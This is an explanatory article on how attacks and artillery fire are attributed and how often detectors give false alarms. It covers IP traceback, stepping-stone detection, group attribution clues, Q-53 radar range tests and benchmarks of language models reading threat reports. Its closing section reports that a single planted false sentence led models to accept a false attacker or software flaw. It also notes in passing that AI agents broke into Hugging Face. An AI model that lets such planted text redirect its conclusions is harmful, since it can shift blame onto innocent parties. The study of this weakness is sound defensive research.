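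A trace starts at the victim's router and checks the tables of neighbouring routers for a match. It then checks the neighbours of each router that has one, and continues until it finds no more matches. If the routers work properly, the result always includes the true path. It may also include false branches, but these tend to be short because each router uses its own hash functions, so a false match at one router doesn't make a false match at the next more likely. For a path of 32 routers, Snoeren and colleagues calculated that the trace would add fewer than five wrong routers on average. Simulations on a real provider's network gave results well below that limit.

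The fingerprints take up about 0.5% as much space as the traffic itself. A minute of full traffic through a router with 16 of the fastest links of the day would have filled 1.2 terabytes, while its fingerprints would have filled 6 gigabytes. They also don't expose what people were sending. But Snoeren and colleagues planned to store only about a minute of fingerprints, so a defender who discovers an intrusion the next morning is hours too late to trace it.

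On a very fast link, a table fills in about five milliseconds, so a system that doesn't know exactly when the packet passed may have to search several tables. If each full table has a 9.2% chance of a false match, searching ten of them gives a 62% chance of at least one false match.

### Why forgery is still possible

Neither scheme came into general use. Marking breaks some packets that are split in transit and conflicts with a common security protocol, and IPv6 has no equivalent of the field that marking uses. *Large-Scale IP Traceback in High-Speed Internet* (2008) adds that, unless the attacker is close to the victim, marking needs either an extremely large number of packets or an infeasible amount of computation. According to Paruchuri and colleagues, the hash-based scheme needs complete or very dense deployment and puts a heavy load on routers.

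Providers also have little incentive to install the equipment, because they would have to pay for it while the benefit would often go to a victim who is another company's customer. Snoeren and colleagues themselves expected that providers might not cooperate closely enough to connect their systems.

A simpler remedy is for each network to discard outgoing packets whose source addresses don't belong to it. This has the same incentive problem, because the filter mostly protects other people. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.6% of the internet's networks take part in MANRS, an industry initiative on routing security that recommends such filtering.

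The internet research group CAIDA measures how many networks still let out packets with forged addresses. Volunteers run a program that sends these packets to CAIDA's servers, which record the ones that arrive. According to CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, in the past year of tests forged packets got out of 242 of 1,592 blocks of addresses (15%), and at least some got out of 202 of 777 networks (26%). The figures exclude computers behind address translators, such as home routers, because those devices can block or rewrite forged packets whether or not the provider filters them.

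The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate that about 25% of networks allowed forgery. There seems to have been little progress since then, although volunteers aren't a random sample and the two estimates may count networks slightly differently. An attacker needs only a few networks that allow forgery, and some have not changed. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NLNOG for Feb 2026* (2026) lists a Dutch network that let forged packets out in March 2017 and was still doing so in February 2026.

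### Following a login through relays

Intruders who need replies can't use a forged address, so they hide their location by logging in to a machine they have already hijacked, and from there to another, before they attack the real target. Security researchers call these intermediate machines stepping stones. Each connection has genuine addresses at both ends, so packet tracing leads only to the last stepping stone.

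To trace the attack further back, a defender has to match incoming connections to outgoing ones. Comparing their contents fails if the traffic is encrypted. *Detecting Stepping Stones* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) uses timing instead. People who type commands pause to think, and about a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the one before. When the intruder starts typing again, both connections become active again at almost the same time.

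Their software treats a connection as idle after half a second without data. It looks for pairs of connections whose idle periods end within 80 milliseconds of each other, always in the same order. It reports a pair if this happens for at least 30% of the idle periods on whichever connection has fewer, and if several matches occur in a row.

Zhang and Paxson tested it on 3,831 connections from a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It found 21 of the 23 stepping stones and made no false reports. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds. On a larger sample from the University of California at Berkeley, it missed 5 of the 47 stepping stones they had found by comparing contents, but found 32 others that the comparison had missed.

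Requiring several matches in a row was essential. When Zhang and Paxson accepted a single match for connections with other machines in between, false reports rose from none to 2,486.

Most of the real stepping stones were harmless, though. Many people log in to one work computer through another, so finding a relay doesn't show whether an intruder is using it. An intruder can defeat the method by delaying the relay's traffic by more than 80 milliseconds, which a person typing would hardly notice. A script that never pauses would also give the software little to compare.

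Newer methods use neural networks to compare the timing and size of packets, but they still have the base-rate problem. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) gives the example of a gateway that handles a million pairs of connections an hour, of which ten belong to a real chain. A detector that finds all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other pairs would raise about 1,010 alarms an hour, 99% of them false. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag at most one unrelated pair in 100,000.

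### Where a perfect trace stops

Investigators have sometimes traced a whole chain back to the attackers. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at the same Berkeley laboratory, noticed intruders in its computers. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) describes how he worked for months with telephone companies and police in the United States and West Germany until they identified and caught the people responsible. The work took patience and willing partners at each stage, and an automated system can't rely on having either.

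More often, even a perfect trace ends at somebody else's machine, like the hijacked computer of the 84-year-old in Lin's example. Some attacks don't require hijacking. An attacker can send ordinary servers requests that give the victim's address as the source, so the servers reply to the victim. If the victim traces the flood of replies, every path ends at one of those servers. Savage and colleagues acknowledged that trace-back finds the source of the traffic, "not necessarily the attacker themselves". An automated counter-attack on the machine at the end of the trace could easily hit a bystander.

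Going further takes legal powers as well as technical skill. Lin describes how investigators in the United States might use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name from an internet provider. The provider may have deleted its records, or many customers may have been sharing one IP address. If it supplies a name, investigators still need a warrant to search the computer for signs of the next link. If the computer is abroad, they have to ask another government for help or break into it themselves. Each relay an intruder adds in another country can add months to the work.

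### Clues to a group

When analysts can trace an attack no further, they compare what the attacker left behind with evidence from earlier attacks. The usual clues include the attackers' servers, tools and choice of victims, according to a 2016 paper by researchers at the security company Kaspersky. SecurityWeek's *False Flags and Mis-Direction in Hacker Attribution* summarises the paper.

A server can be strong evidence of who ran an attack, but only for a short time. Attackers need machines to send commands and collect stolen data, and they often use the same ones against several victims. If malicious software at two companies contacts the same private server in the same week, the same people probably ran both attacks. A year later, someone else may have that address. A server that hosts thousands of unrelated websites is weak evidence at any time.

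Programmers also reuse their own work, so an odd encryption routine or a repeated password can connect two attacks. But code leaks, people sell it, and anyone can download many hacking tools for free. These clues are also easy to plant. A group that Kaspersky calls TigerMilk attacked the Peruvian military and government with software that carried a digital certificate from Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Kaspersky's researchers could think of no reason to use that certificate except to get the Stuxnet team blamed.

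Language and working hours suggest a region at best. A program may contain comments in Russian, or its compile times may all fall between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in one time zone. But Moscow shares its time zone with Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi, and the compile times come from the attacker's own clock, which the attacker can change. AI agents weaken the timing clue further because they can run at any hour, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked through a weekend.

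The choice of victims may show a motive. An attacker who breaks into only one country's embassies is probably after that country's secrets, though several governments may want them. The targets of a group called Wild Neutron varied so widely that nobody could say who was behind it. One suggestion was that paying clients chose its targets.

Finally, analysts look at the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of them called ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as keeping access after the victim restarts a computer. A technique is a general way to achieve that aim, such as scheduling a task that runs malicious software every day. A procedure is how one group carries out the technique, down to the name of the task and the command it runs. ATT&CK also lists the techniques that public reports have linked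 to each known group, so analysts or software can compare a new intrusion with the list.

Matches on techniques are often weak evidence because so many groups use the same ones. Suppose group A sends a deceptive email in 80% of its attacks and other attackers do so in 70% of theirs. If A had a 20% chance of being responsible before such an email was found, finding it would raise that to only 22%. An unusual procedure is much better evidence. A failure to match may also be weak evidence, since ATT&CK relies on published reports and a group may use techniques nobody has reported.

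### From intrusions to a named group

Analysts often start without a suspect. They group intrusions that share rare features into a cluster, give it a provisional label, and merge it with another cluster if they find enough in common. A name such as APT28 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat") therefore begins as a label for a set of intrusions, and analysts may use it without knowing who carried them out. Companies see different intrusions and choose their own names, so APT28 is also called Sofacy, Pawn Storm, Tsar Team and Fancy Bear. Even when people treat these names as equivalent, the companies' clusters may not match exactly.

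Clusters can also grow through weak links. If intrusion 1 shares a server with intrusion 2, and intrusion 2 shares some code with intrusion 3, the cluster can include intrusions 1 and 3 even though they have nothing in common. If each link is 90% likely to be right and the links are independent, the chance that all five links in a chain are right is only 59%. A wrong link also affects later cases, because the wrongly added intruder's habits become part of the group's profile, which analysts then use to judge the next case.

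The Kaspersky researchers say it is relatively easy to connect an attack to a group but difficult to connect the group to a region or a government. A large library of past intrusions helps with the first task but can't show who pays the group.

Intelligence analysts often use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the US Central Intelligence Agency, to avoid settling on the first plausible suspect. They list every reasonable explanation and check how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Suppose investigators find group A's malicious software on a victim's computer. A may have carried out the attack, another group may have bought the same software, or someone may have copied it to frame A. The software fits all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right. The analysts then look for evidence that would be surprising under one of the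 explanations, such as a server that only A controlled. The method can't help if the right explanation isn't on the list.

### Three clues and an impostor

To see how much difference an impostor can make, suppose group A commits 20% of all attacks. Three clues each appear in 80% of A's attacks and in 10% of everyone else's, and a new attack shows all three.

If the clues are independent, all three appear together in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, of A's attacks and in 0.1% of the others. Out of 10,000 attacks, all three clues appear in 1,024 of the 2,000 that A commits and in 8 of the 8,000 that others commit. If an attack shows all three clues, the probability that A is responsible is therefore 1,024/1,032, or about 99%.

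If 5% of the other attacks come from people who deliberately copy all three clues, that adds 400 attacks that look just like A's. The probability then falls to 1,024/1,432, or about 72%, although the evidence from the new attack hasn't changed.

| Share of other attacks that copy A | A's attacks with all three clues | Others' attacks with all three clues | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|---|---|
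| None | 1,024 | 8 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,024 | 88 | 92% |
| 5% | 1,024 | 408 | 72% |
| 20% | 1,024 | 1,606 | 39% |

The answer depends heavily on how common copying is, and nobody has a good count, because investigators record a successful impostor's attack as A's. Copying certainly happens. The Olympic Destroyer attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics carried planted evidence. The share of copied attacks probably also varies from case to case, because impostors have more reason to imitate a famous group than an obscure one, and more reason to hide their identity when the victim is likely to retaliate.

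More clues of the same kind don't solve the problem. Suppose investigators find a fourth clue that is also in 80% of A's attacks but that impostors always copy. With 5% copying, the probability that A did it falls slightly, from 72% to 67%, because the clue appears more often in impostors' attacks than in A's. If impostors can't copy the fourth clue and it appears in only 10% of their attacks, the probability rises to 95%.

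The best evidence is therefore something the impostor doesn't know about or would find too hard to fake. Hidden monitoring provides stronger evidence than published code and ATT&CK entries, which anyone can read. Lin describes honeypots (decoy computers that let defenders secretly watch how an intruder works) and instruments that a government places in advance in networks an adversary might use. Such instruments reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. An impostor who copied the code from an attack like that could still fail to produce the right traffic in a distant network.

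### Words for confidence

US intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. Under their standards, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Under the same standards, analysts should not combine a probability and a confidence level in one sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

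The impostor example shows why it is useful to report both a probability and a confidence level. An analyst who ignored copying would conclude that A was almost certainly responsible. One who assumed 5% copying would call A's responsibility likely, at 72%, but should have low confidence in that judgement, because the 5% is a guess and other reasonable guesses would give anything from 39% to 92%. Reporting only the 72% would hide this uncertainty, and reporting only "low confidence" would leave out the estimate.

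Words such as "likely" also mean different things to different organizations. British agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55–75%, while private companies use their own scales or none. In the cases that Davis and colleagues reviewed, investigators had no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. Two companies may therefore both report "high confidence" based on very different evidence. Even when two reports agree, both may rely on the same planted clue.

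Governments often have the evidence that is hardest to fake. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, one of the Kaspersky researchers, told SecurityWeek that large signals intelligence agencies are the best equipped to attribute attacks because they can see far more communications than private researchers can. But these agencies are reluctant to publish their evidence, since it could reveal how they got it. Outsiders then see a confident accusation supported only by weaker clues and can't tell how much stronger the secret evidence is.

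## Range tests of a counter-battery radar

The U.S. Army developed the AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, to replace the AN/TPQ-36 and AN/TPQ-37. Like them, it traces a shell's path back to where it was fired, but it can also rotate its antenna to search in every direction. In a range test, the testers know where each weapon is and when it fires, so they can count the radar's mistakes. Two such tests in the Arizona desert provide much of the public evidence on how often a modern counter-battery radar is wrong.

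In the first test, in the spring of 2014, soldiers operated four Q-53 radars at Yuma Proving Ground while gun crews fired 2,873 projectiles. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official who judges whether new weapons work, rated the radar "not operationally effective". According to DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System*, the radar reported far too many false targets and had difficulty locating weapons that fired in volleys. It also broke down too often and was vulnerable to hacking. The U.S. Army put off full production, had the software changed and repeated the test a year later. It had wanted fewer false alarms since at least February 2006, when its *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R2 Exhibit)* listed this as one of the new radar's aims.

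DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) describes the second test. In June 2015, two crews of five soldiers operated two radars at Yuma for about 500 hours in total, mostly in 72-hour scenarios. Gun crews fired 1,542 mortar bombs, artillery shells and rockets, usually ten per mission. Testers placed a third radar near a Marine Corps air station for part of the test to see whether the software would mistake aircraft for shells.

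The crews used three search modes. In the 360-degree mode, the antenna rotates and covers a radius of 20 km. In the 90-degree normal mode, it covers a quarter of the horizon out to about 50 km. The 90-degree short-range mode has a shorter range than the normal mode but detects more of the shells fired nearby.

### Locating the weapon

The radar's strength was locating weapons. It met the Army's accuracy limits in every condition except artillery firing volleys in the 90-degree modes. In those modes, the Army allows an error of 30 m or 0.3% of the distance to the weapon, apparently whichever is larger, which would be 60 m at 20 km. In the 360-degree mode, it allows 50 m or 0.5% for mortars and 75 m or 1% for artillery and rockets.

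The limits apply to the median error (CEP). In *Tackling Complex Problems*, Avery and Shaw analysed the 2014 data for the Institute for Defense Analyses and found that the largest errors were far larger than a bell curve would produce. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, fitted much better.

Suppose two radars each have a median error of 30 m. Both would pass the Army's test, but they could differ in how often they make large errors. If the first radar's errors were lognormal, with about two-thirds between 11 and 82 m (a spread invented for this example), one estimate in ten would be off by more than 108 m and one in a hundred by more than 300 m, so it would occasionally place the gun in the wrong street. If the second radar's errors followed a circular normal distribution, those figures would be 55 m and 77 m.

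### Rounds the radar missed

The Army requires the radar to detect 85% of projectiles fired one at a time, and in 2015 it generally met or nearly met that figure. Detection depends heavily on the shape of the projectile's path. In the 2014 data for the 360-degree mode, Avery and Shaw found that detection of artillery shells fired at 30 degrees dropped sharply when the gun was about 12 km away. The radar could still detect shells fired at 60 degrees from much farther away, because a high path keeps a shell clear of the terrain for longer. In 2015 the same mode missed too many mortar bombs fired over less than 2.5 km, which spend little time in the radar's view.

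The radar did much worse against mortar volleys, detecting far fewer than 85% of the bombs when three mortars near each other fired together. DOT&E suggests that several bombs close together can look like one larger object, which the software classifies as something else, such as an aircraft. An attentive operator might notice the tracks on the screen, but the radar still gives no location for the mortars.

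Two other results fit this explanation. Artillery volleys, with shells typically 4 seconds apart, caused less trouble than mortar volleys, with bombs typically 2 seconds apart. The radar also performed as well as usual when weapons at six separate places fired at six targets at once, although the testers ran only four such missions. The difficulty seems to come from how close together the rounds are, rather than how many are in the air.

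Many armies fire in volleys, but the Army had no written requirement for detecting them. Because of this, the office that manages the radar had no plans in 2014 to fix the radar's problem with volleys. By 2015 the Army was drafting a requirement of 85% detection in the 90-degree mode, but only for projectiles more than 2 seconds apart. Half of the mortar bombs in the test volleys were closer together than that, so a radar could miss all of that half and still meet the requirement.

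A software fault made the radar miss some missions altogether. In the 90-degree modes, the radar uses a digital terrain map to aim its beams just above the ground. The software incorrectly calculated each height along the skyline partly from the previous one, so the errors accumulated. This hardly mattered on flat ground, but in mountains the beams could end up so high that most shells passed underneath them. The conditions for the fault were present in 18 of 188 missions, or nearly 10%.

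Faults like this make a blank screen weak evidence that nobody fired. If a radar has an independent 15% chance of missing each round, it will almost never miss all ten rounds of a mission. But if its beams are too high, that one fault can make it miss all ten. When an army denies shelling a village because its radar recorded no outgoing fire, the radar may have been unable to detect it.

### A perfect score for mortars

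The radar also has to classify each projectile as a mortar bomb, an artillery shell or a rocket. Its software labels a projectile "mortar" unless it has information suggesting something else. The radar correctly labelled every mortar bomb fired singly, but it would have got the same score by labelling every projectile a mortar bomb, so this result is weak evidence that it can tell the types apart.

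Because of the default, the radar often labelled rockets and artillery shells as mortar bombs. For rounds fired singly, it did not meet the 85% requirement for either rockets or artillery, except for artillery in the short-range mode.

Suppose an enemy fires 100 mortar bombs and 100 artillery shells, and the software labels all the bombs and half the shells "mortar". Of the 150 rounds with that label, 50 are shells, so the label is right only two times in three. An "artillery" label would be right every time in this example, although the radar is worse at recognising artillery.

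DOT&E notes that commanders use the type of weapon to infer the firing unit's type and strength. The radar's weapon label can therefore affect who is blamed for an attack as well as how commanders respond. If a militia has only mortars and the army supporting it has howitzers, labelling a howitzer shell "mortar" would wrongly suggest that the militia fired it.

### Firings that never happened

False targets had been the worst problem in 2014, and the new software greatly reduced them. The table gives the number of false targets per 12 hours of operation, for which the Army's limit was 1.

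| Search mode | 2014 | 2015 | 2015, near the airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360-degree | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90-degree normal | 20.6 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 90-degree short-range | 32.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Most of the false targets in 2015 appeared when testers knew of no projectile or aircraft nearby. When the radar presented a false target as an ordinary one, the operator couldn't tell that it was false. Soldiers could then receive precise coordinates for a weapon that didn't exist, and DOT&E warned that units might fire at places with no enemy.

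The average for the short-range mode includes an unexplained burst, in which one radar reported 23 false targets in 1.8 hours. Without the burst, the rate would have been 3.6 per 12 hours, still well over the limit. The rates with and without the burst imply a total of about 50 false targets in roughly 90 hours, so the burst accounted for nearly half of them.

This also makes the published uncertainty too small. DOT&E gives an 80% confidence interval of 5.4 to 7.9 for the short-range mode. That is about the interval one gets by assuming that false targets arrive independently at a steady rate, which they plainly didn't. A crew using this mode might see hardly any false targets on one day and dozens on the next.

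Near the airfield, the false-target rate in the 90-degree normal mode was almost nine times as high as elsewhere. DOT&E's *Q-53*, a short summary of the test, gives activity at the air station as the likely cause. The full report is more cautious, because the testers had too little data to match false targets with flights. The zero for the 360-degree mode is weak evidence of a low rate, because it comes from only 11 hours of operation. A radar with a true rate of 1.8 per 12 hours would produce no false targets in 11 hours about one time in five.

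### How many alerts are real

Whether a crew should believe an alert also depends on the base rate, here how often anyone is firing. If hostile weapons fire *f* rounds a day, the radar detects a share *d* of them, and it reports *r* false targets per 12 hours, then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d f}{d f + 2r}$$

In a quiet sector with two real firings a day, each a single round, a radar that detects 85% of firings would detect 1.7 a day on average. If it also produced 0.5 false targets per 12 hours, or one a day, the probability that an alert was real would be 1.7/2.7, or 63%. At 6.6 false targets per 12 hours, or 13.2 a day, that probability would fall to 1.7/14.9, or about 11%.

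| False targets per 12 hours | Alerts that are real, 2 firings a day | Alerts that are real, 40 firings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (360-degree mode, 2015) | 63% | 97% |
| 1 (the Army's limit) | 46% | 94% |
| 6.6 (short-range mode, 2015) | 11% | 72% |
| 32.3 (short-range mode, 2014) | 3% | 34% |

If a radar in the quiet sector exactly met the Army's limit, more than half its alerts would be false. In 2015 the Army was planning to relax the limit to one false target per 6 hours, at which only 30% of the alerts would be real. Moving a radar in the 90-degree normal mode to a site like the one near the airfield would have a larger effect, cutting the share of alerts that are real from 55% to 12%.

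Crews on the range saw a much higher share of real alerts than they would on a border where a ceasefire was mostly holding, because the guns fired more than 100 rounds a day during the scenarios. At 100 rounds a day and 85% detection, about 87% of alerts would be real even in the short-range mode. Soldiers who learned to trust the radar on the range would trust it far too much on such a border.

Real attacks often involve several rounds, so a crew can wait for a second detection from the same spot. This helps if false targets are scattered, but it helps less if whatever produced 23 of them in 1.8 hours can also produce several in one place. An independent second sensor is a better check. C-RAM, the American system that warns bases of incoming fire, can require at least two sensors to detect a round before it sounds the alarm. Suppose the second sensor confirms 85% of the radar's real detections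 and 5% of its false ones. In the quiet sector with 6.6 false targets per 12 hours, requiring confirmation would raise the share of alerts that are real from 11% to 69%, but it would also discard 15% of the real firings the radar had detected.

### After the second test

The Army approved full production on 22 December 2015, two months after the test report. By then the managers were testing a fix for the terrain fault and planning software changes to address volleys, false targets and classification. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to upgrade TPQ-53 radar microelectronics to improve accuracy* describes a planned $4.1 million contract to reduce false locations and improve classification in cluttered surroundings.

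It is hard to tell from public sources how well the changes worked. The Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2019) reports that the radar met all the performance thresholds it lists, but none of these covers false targets or volleys. The Army had also lowered some of the thresholds in 2016, including the required average time between serious failures, which fell from 185 hours to 91. According to Inside Defense, a colonel back from Iraq told reporters that the radar had been "exceptionally reliable" there. That is encouraging, but a radar that rarely breaks down can still report false targets.

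In the summer of 2021, the Army tested a longer-range version with civilian operators. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* reports that this version did better than the 2015 version in preliminary results, but that it was too early to judge whether the radar was effective. The Army has since developed new receiver electronics, partly to withstand jamming. *Counterfire Radars*, HigherGov's summary of the Army's budget request, lists developmental tests in fiscal year 2025 and a follow-on operational test planned to end in fiscal year 2026. Units are due to get the equipment from 2030. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, but neither test seems to have produced public error rates.

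The Marine Corps has tested its own radar for this job, the G/ATOR. In May 2018 it could track the projectiles it was meant to track, but its software was unstable, according to DOT&E's *G/ATOR* for 2018. A full test followed in November and December. According to DOT&E's *G/ATOR* for 2019, the testing left out some of the required targets and environments. The detailed results are classified, so the Q-53's published false-target rates can't show whether other radars do better.

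### What a firing range leaves out

The 2015 test was fairly realistic in some ways. Soldiers operated the radars day and night and moved them as they would in a campaign. The analysts kept missions in which shells flew partly outside the search sector. But the analysts left out a period when the radars were on similar frequencies and could interfere with each other. The soldiers responsible for the frequencies had let this happen, and soldiers in a war could do the same.

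The sample of weapons was also limited. Apart from two types of rocket, the gun crews fired American munitions chosen to resemble an enemy's. The test included no 240 mm rockets, no 122 mm artillery shells and no rocket volleys. The crews fired from positions chosen in advance, and in 2014 they used so few positions that Avery and Shaw had trouble separating the effects of distance, launch angle and direction. Both tests took place in one desert, so the results may not hold in a wet forest or a city.

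Above all, the gun crews had little reason to deceive the radar. A real enemy can fire from behind a ridge, fire volleys because they are hard to detect, or try to jam the receiver. Army teams did carry out electronic and cyber attacks during one 72-hour period in 2015, but the cybersecurity analysis is in a classified annex. In 2021, DOT&E was still asking for a new operational test with enemy munitions and countermeasures.

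## Tests of automated cyber attribution

The testers at Yuma knew where every gun was because they had chosen the positions. People who test attribution software can rarely arrange the attacks themselves, because they don't control foreign intelligence services. Most of them instead use attacks that someone has already attributed and check whether the software gives the same answer.

### How software names an attacker

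The tester gives the software evidence, such as a malicious program, a list of techniques or a written report. The software picks a group, usually from a fixed list, and the tester compares its answer with a label naming the group responsible. Precision is the share of the software's answers that match the labels, and recall is the share of the labelled cases that it finds. Suppose the software names APT28 ten times and is right eight times, but APT28 was behind sixteen of the attacks. Its precision for that group is 80% and its recall is 50%. Testers often combine the two in a score called F1, their harmonic mean, which here is about 0.62.

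In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of 12 groups a malicious program came from, using features such as the text inside the program. They kept a fifth of the samples for testing. Their best conventional classifier had a precision of 91% and a recall of 90%, but it had to choose one of the 12 groups even when someone else had written the program.

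They then built a version that can abstain. It has two yes-or-no classifiers for each group and runs them in order, starting with the most reliable. The first classifier that is confident enough supplies the name, and if none is, the software gives no answer. On the same 12 groups, this version made 52% fewer wrong attributions and only 3% fewer right ones.

In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups that the software had never seen. It abstained on 94% of those samples, and Williams and colleagues report 92% precision on samples from the groups it did know. But a defender wouldn't know which samples came from known groups. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unseen groups, and the software would wrongly attribute about 52 of them to a group it knew. Even if it named the right group for all the other 130, only 130 of its 182 answers, or 71%, would be right.

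### Where the right answers come from

Most labels come from reports that security companies publish about attacks. A label therefore records a company's conclusion, which may be wrong. When it is, the test scores software as correct for repeating the mistake and as incorrect for identifying the real attacker.

Researchers often cannot check one company's label against another's. For *The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026), Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues used a language model to extract attackers, victims and technical details from 13,308 reports covering two decades. Any two vendors typically overlapped very little, both in the groups they tracked and in what they published about the same group. In the reports that described specific attacks, 55% of the groups appeared only once.

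Vendors also concentrate on certain regions and industries, so a group's recorded attacks partly depend on which vendors tracked it. If a company with mostly Japanese customers writes most of the reports on a group, software can learn to associate the group with Japan, even though it may also attack many other countries unobserved.

One attacker can also have several names, and how a tester handles these aliases can change the results a lot. Suarez-Roman and colleagues started with 4,241 names for attackers and reduced them to 2,722 by merging spelling variants and known aliases. Published lists of aliases disagree, so they treated two names as equivalent only if three of five lists matched them. In the reports that Qian used, a model might answer "Winnti Group" where the answer key has "APT41". Accepting such aliases raised one model's measured precision on group names from 0.39 to 0.57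 without any change in its answers.

Williams and colleagues found 514 malicious programs in both of their datasets, and 99% had matching labels. This suggests few clerical errors, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the labels in both datasets may come from the same vendor's conclusion.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes a test with a more reliable answer key, because two researchers checked every instance of attack activity against the underlying data. Five models received the raw logs from attack scenarios. Their tasks concerned what the attacker did on the machines, such as moving from one to another, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can identify the attacker.

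### Reading a full-length report

Much of the research on language models tests whether a model can extract the attacker's name from a report, which is easier than attribution. Even on this task, early results were inflated because researchers often used a single sentence or paragraph. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave three models 350 complete reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, and asked for the group, the date the campaign began, the software flaws the attackers used and how they got in.

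The models named the group with a precision of 0.87 to 0.89, which is poor given that the name is usually printed in the report. When a model had to get both the group and the starting date right, precision fell to between 0.72 and 0.77. Training the models further on similar reports lowered their precision on the group's name alone to between 0.68 and 0.80.

Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but their evidence for this is weaker. They asked each model the same questions ten times, with its randomness set as low as possible. The intervals for the models' average scores were at most 0.02 wide when the models were reading reports, and up to 0.06 wide when they answered from memory about a group's habits and origins. Individual answers can still change from run to run when the average is stable, which would matter to an analyst working on one case.

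Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for group names and 0.25 for campaigns, and further training raised these to 0.25 and 0.48. They describe the models as overconfident, but these figures alone don't show that, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction.

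All three models are now old. In October 2026, Qian published a larger test on the same collection, covering 354 campaigns in 315 distinct reports. It used two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a more powerful one, GPT-6.1-Sol, for comparison. The cheap models found 96–98% of the correct group names in the held-out reports, but only 28–34% of the names they gave were correct. Across groups, flaws and techniques, precision (the share of answers that were correct) ranged from 3% to 34%.

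These figures look far worse than the earlier ones largely because the scoring was deliberately strict. The answer key lists only the main group, flaws and techniques in each campaign, but every name the model extracts counts as an answer. If a report on an APT28 attack mentions that Lazarus once used a similar tool, and the model lists both groups, one of its answers is marked wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 flaws per report, while the key never had more than two. A precision of 0.3 for group names therefore doesn't mean that the model blamed the wrong group in 70% of the reports.

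Other scoring rules give very different results. Suarez-Roman and colleagues had experts compare a model's answers with 100 reports, and their extraction software got an overall F1 of 0.94. They even counted some true answers as errors because the model had added facts from outside the report, such as a motive the text didn't mention. An analyst might welcome these additions, but they make it harder to tell what each report is evidence for.

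Qian had other language models sort a sample of 360 answers by type of mistake. From this sample, Qian estimated that 1.2% of all false positives had no support in the text, 65.6% were background mentions (names that appeared in the report but had no part in the attack), and 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key. The models therefore rarely invented names, but they often failed to distinguish a group that carried out an attack from one that the report merely mentioned. A person should still check a sample of these judgements, which Qian plans to do.

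The ECE of 0.53 to 0.94 reflects severe overconfidence, because the models' stated confidence averaged 80% or more. The most powerful model did no better than the cheap ones, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94. Strict scoring explains only part of the high ECE. In Qian's breakdown, about 10% of all answers seem to be correct. Counting the relevant answers missing from the key as correct would raise that to about 30%, still far below the stated confidence.

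How often a model repeated a group name across reruns was a better guide, but it could fail for the most consistent names, which a defender would rely on most. In a simulated review that started with those names, 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

### One planted sentence

Qian also tested the effect of false statements by adding one false sentence, in a matching style, to each of 45 reports and running the two cheap models again.

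| Added sentence | Effect measured | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the attack on a false organisation | Model accepts the organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Says the attackers used a false software flaw | Model accepts the flaw | 95.6% | 100% |
| Mentions a false flaw but says it is unrelated | Model links it to the attack anyway | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the true flaw | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

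Qian's headline result is that one sentence containing a false software flaw flips 95.6–100% of confident judgements. The result for a false organisation is more relevant to attribution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false organisation in 33 of the 45 reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash accepted it in 43. The models were about as confident in the planted flaws as in the real ones, so a reader couldn't have used their confidence to tell them apart.

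The models were arguably not wrong, because Qian had asked them to extract the claims in a report, and the altered report contained a false one. A person who had only that page might have written down the same name, though a careful reader would probably have noticed that it conflicted with the rest of the report. The experiment doesn't show that a model investigating an intrusion from server logs would be equally easy to mislead, because Qian never gave the models raw evidence or scored them on working out who was behind a campaign.

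The result matters more if a model's reading of a report triggers further action. Someone who slipped one false sentence into a report that other systems rely on could redirect the blame, and a rule such as "act only above 90% confidence" often wouldn't prevent this. Qian left GPT-6.1-Sol out of this experiment to save money, so we don't know whether the most powerful models would be harder to mislead.

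### Systems with better scores

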